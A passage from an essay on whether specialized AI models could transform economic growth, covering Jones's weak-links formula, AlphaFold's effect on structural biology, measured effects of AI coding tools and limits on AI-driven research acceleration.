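| 0.3 | Can't move | 99.995% | 99.8% |

Covering only the half of domains that take the least compute to train for would save a lot of FLOP, but it would fall well short of all these levels of coverage. An ecosystem of purely cognitive models may not be able to reach them. If half of all labour is cognitive, models that did all cognitive work would cover only 50% of labour, and output would rise by a factor of at most 2.5 with capital fixed, or 4 if capital keeps pace. The ecosystem would need robots, or would have to help people invent good ones quickly.

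### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the uncovered tasks "weak links". The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

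Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a simple formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks. This is the *GATE* formula for workers who can't move, applied to GDP as a whole. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinite free software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 0.9% if σ is 0.3.

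If AI automates all cognitive labour, s is a third, because labour receives about two-thirds of GDP and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. GDP then rises by about 19% if σ is 0.3 (their draft gives 18%) and more than triples if σ is 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, cites another of Jones's calculations, in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

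The 19% gain happens once and assumes that displaced cognitive workers do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and were as good at them as existing workers, labour in those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48%. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes time, so the actual gain would probably start near 19% and rise.

Some evidence supports the low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two recent papers that find values from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, since part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. The share of US business income that goes to computers also fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown vastly.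 If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

But σ describes the whole economy, and a forecaster needs a value for the tasks that an ecosystem of models doesn't cover. Some of those tasks may be easy to do without, but nobody has measured this.

### Automation so far, and what it implies

The share of tasks done by machines has already risen a long way without an explosion in economic growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while average growth in income per person stayed near 2% a year. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra capital and labour don't explain. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from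 people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster.

These numbers depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the lower bound on the machines' advantage in the private business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The history fits the weak-links account, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

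They also simulate the future, with automation of both goods and the production of new ideas:

| Scenario | Growth | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Depends on whether the last tasks ever become automatable |
| AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry | Over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 | Growth explodes before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

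In the first scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Three versions of the scenario look the same for about 75 years, whether machines eventually do all tasks, almost all of them, or never do the last few percent. An observer could therefore learn very little from growth statistics about whether the economy is heading for explosive growth.

The third version is the worst for an ecosystem of models that can't do every task. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would eventually be about 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

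Jones keeps revising the simulations, and the draft includes a warning that the numbers may change. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the highest growth rate reached by 2040 in the fast scenario to 13%, still less than half the rate Cotra's definition requires.

### Why others expect faster growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links. AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years, while economists publish papers in which output is 4% higher by 2040. Economists also disagree with each other about the near-term effect. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7.

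Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts Jones's model but disputes his inputs. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. After that, the elasticity would matter little, since people would no longer have to do the tasks that limit growth. Energy would be one of the new limits. People might still do some tasks, such as playing professional sports, but the blogger doubts that growth depends on them.

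The blogger has a fair point about the data, since Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023 and could hardly show a change that began with recent general models. But the forecast relies on extending trends in cognitive benchmarks to physical work by 2030. General models have only just become competitive with specialized robot policies in simulation, and success rates there are still low.

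The two sides disagree mostly about the last tasks to be automated. Specialized models that cover the easy half of the economy wouldn't change either forecast much, so predicting when models and robots will cover the hardest essential tasks is more useful than forecasting from average coverage.

A transformation can also fail to show up in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that faster progress on cancer, heart disease and other illnesses could matter more to people than the extra income. Jones warns that weak links delay the gains from AI but may speed up the harm, because damaging one link is enough to cause it. A model that only writes software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If a disaster on that scale counts as transformative, AI could be transformative even if it can do only a tiny share of tasks.

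### What AlphaFold has changed

Of the specialized models, AlphaFold has the best claim to have changed a field. An analysis publicized by Google DeepMind and conducted by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures than researchers who did not. Their structures were also more often unlike known ones.

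With AlphaFold available, laboratories measured more protein structures rather than fewer. A predicted shape helps researchers interpret their X-ray data and choose which proteins to study, so the predictions made experiments more productive. Prediction and measurement are complements here, so automating prediction made measurement, which AlphaFold does not do, more valuable.

One weakness of the comparison is that the scientists who adopted AlphaFold early may already have been more ambitious. Submitted structures are also several steps away from a new medicine. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, one of them spent working out the shape of its target. A perfect structure model would save a year, or about 8%, unless knowing the structure also made drugs less likely to fail in trials. That second effect could be much larger, but measuring it will take many years of trial results.

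Broader evidence on AI in science shows the same gap between individual and collective output. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41 million natural science papers in a 2026 *Nature* article. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI-augmented research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards problems with plenty of data. Plentiful data also lets developers train good specialized models.

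Ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so AI surely doesn't account for all of the threefold difference in papers. One of the field's most-cited results, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, reported that a materials-discovery model helped a company's scientists find 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

### What coding tools have changed

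Software has the best evidence, because developers record each step of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. Both developers in a pair had been about equally active over the previous twelve weeks.

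They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a second kind of tool edits code alongside the developer, and the newest agents work alone until a task is finished. With all three in use, the effects shrank at each stage of production:

| Stage | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
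| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits led to only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for people to review changes and decide what to release. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At that value, unlimited free output from a stage that accounts for half of the cost would raise final output by only 26%.

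In four app marketplaces, they found that the number of new apps rose, sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them, and the data fit both explanations. Either way, new apps also need users' attention, which a coding model doesn't supply.

Because nobody assigned the tools at random, developers may have adopted them just as they were about to do more work. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI and by looking for differences in activity before adoption, and found no sign that this timing explains the results. A bigger limitation is that they could see little of the software companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the economic value.

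Other measurements give smaller effects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions in 30 million commits. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and has raised developers' quarterly output, measured in online contributions, by 3.6%. Their study covers a wider group of developers, many of whom use AI lightly, and its averages include earlier, weaker tools.

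Randomized trials should show how much AI speeds up work, but they have become harder to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower between February and June 2025. It began a larger trial that August, but METR (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understates the speed-up.

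### The route through AI research

An ecosystem might transform the economy without covering most of it, if it covers the work of improving AI. Karnofsky calls this PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He argues that for most of history, new ideas produced more resources, which supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI that can do research would restore the loop, because people can build more computers as fast as resources allow. The first systems could help build later ones, including systems for tasks the ecosystem did not yet cover.

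Coding looks like the natural place to start. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a milestone called the "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Its job is specialized, even if the underlying model is general. The group places this milestone before a separate one for AI that also matches researchers at deciding which experiments to run, so even in this fast forecast coding is only the first step.

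Jones's formula gives a rough estimate of how much automating programming alone would speed up research. Suppose programming accounts for a fifth of a laboratory's research spending, and the rest goes to other staff and chips for experiments. Unlimited free programming would then speed up research by 25% if the elasticity is 0.5, or by 8% at the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. Programmers who moved into choosing and interpreting experiments would add to that. But more code wouldn't provide more chips for experiments, which take up a large part of a leading laboratory's budget.

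Whether the gains compound is a separate matter. Each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for the next improvement, but the next one is usually harder to find. In this invented example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If AI does all of the research, each doubling also doubles the amount of research done per year. If AI does only half of it, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed supply of everything else, the benefit fades:

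| Doubling | Research needed | Time if AI does all the research | Time if AI does half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Third | 2.25 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Fourth | 3.38 | 0.42 | 1.90 |

Progress accelerates if AI automates all of the research work but slows down if it automates only half, even with the same number of AI researchers. Each improvement makes the automated half more abundant, so the other half limits progress. People who expect a rapid acceleration can answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, and that AI's share of the work will grow. Both replies are plausible. How far the first one holds depends on whether useful experiments have to be as large as the latest training runs.

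A September 2026 paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that the feedback from AI into AI research is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. This agrees with the coding data, in which most of the gain disappears before release. The conclusion applies to the tools of 2026 and may not hold if the uncovered half shrinks.

Economic models are poorly suited to predicting this. *GATE* lets investment improve chips and algorithms, but it doesn't allow AI to automate research itself. Jones and Tonetti's model does automate the production of ideas, including the loop in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. But it assumes that producing ideas takes the same mix of tasks as producing everything else, so it can't represent research being automated before care work or plumbing, which is the case that matters most for an ecosystem of specialized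 models. Davidson's model comes closer, since its research tasks take somewhat less compute to automate than tasks in the general economy.

Chip design adds a slower feedback loop. A specialist that designs better chips raises the FLOP that each dollar buys, which would help every other training run. But the chips must be made in factories that take years to build, and companies already change chip designs about as often as manufacturing allows. Even AlphaChip's effect on layout quality is disputed. Coding specialists affect algorithms within weeks, so if either kind of specialist starts a feedback loop, it will probably be the coding one.

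### Connecting the specialists

Every estimate of coverage so far leaves out the work between tasks. Somebody has to notice that a protein's shape matters to a disease, ask the structure model for it, see that one region of the predicted structure is unreliable, and decide what a chemist should make next. A set of models may cover every task and do none of this work. Jones's example of choosing which matrix to invert is also work between tasks. So is the work of the reviewers in the software data, who connect the coding agent's output to a product that other people can use.

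Suppose connecting work makes up 10% of a research project and specialized models do the other 90% for free. If the number of people doing the connecting work stays fixed, output can grow to at most 10 times its original level when the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.5, and 2.7 times when it is 0.3. If everyone else on the project learns to do connecting work too, these limits rise to 100 and 27 times. Excellent specialized models could therefore still produce a great deal if scientists became coordinators, provided there are enough scientists and the models' errors are easy to spot.

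Ordinary software can do some of the connecting. It handles fixed series of steps well, such as passing each new DNA sequence to a structure model and storing the result. But the steps in research rarely stay fixed for long. After a surprising result, the right next step might be to repeat the measurement, question the model or drop the project, and a script contains only the options its programmer foresaw.

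Automating the rest probably takes a general model, because the model has to understand what the customer wants, know roughly what each specialist can do, and judge answers in fields where it isn't the expert. In the robot experiments, only the larger of the two coordinators helped much, which is a small example of the difficulty.

A general model that coordinates the specialists would be something like the single model that the ecosystem was supposed to replace, though perhaps smaller. It can leave protein structures and weather to the specialists, so training it could take less compute than training a model that does everything itself. But coordinating a long project is close to Cotra's long-horizon case, which would push the compute requirement back up. A forecaster could estimate the requirement by giving general models of different sizes the same specialists and measuring how long a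 project each can finish without human help.
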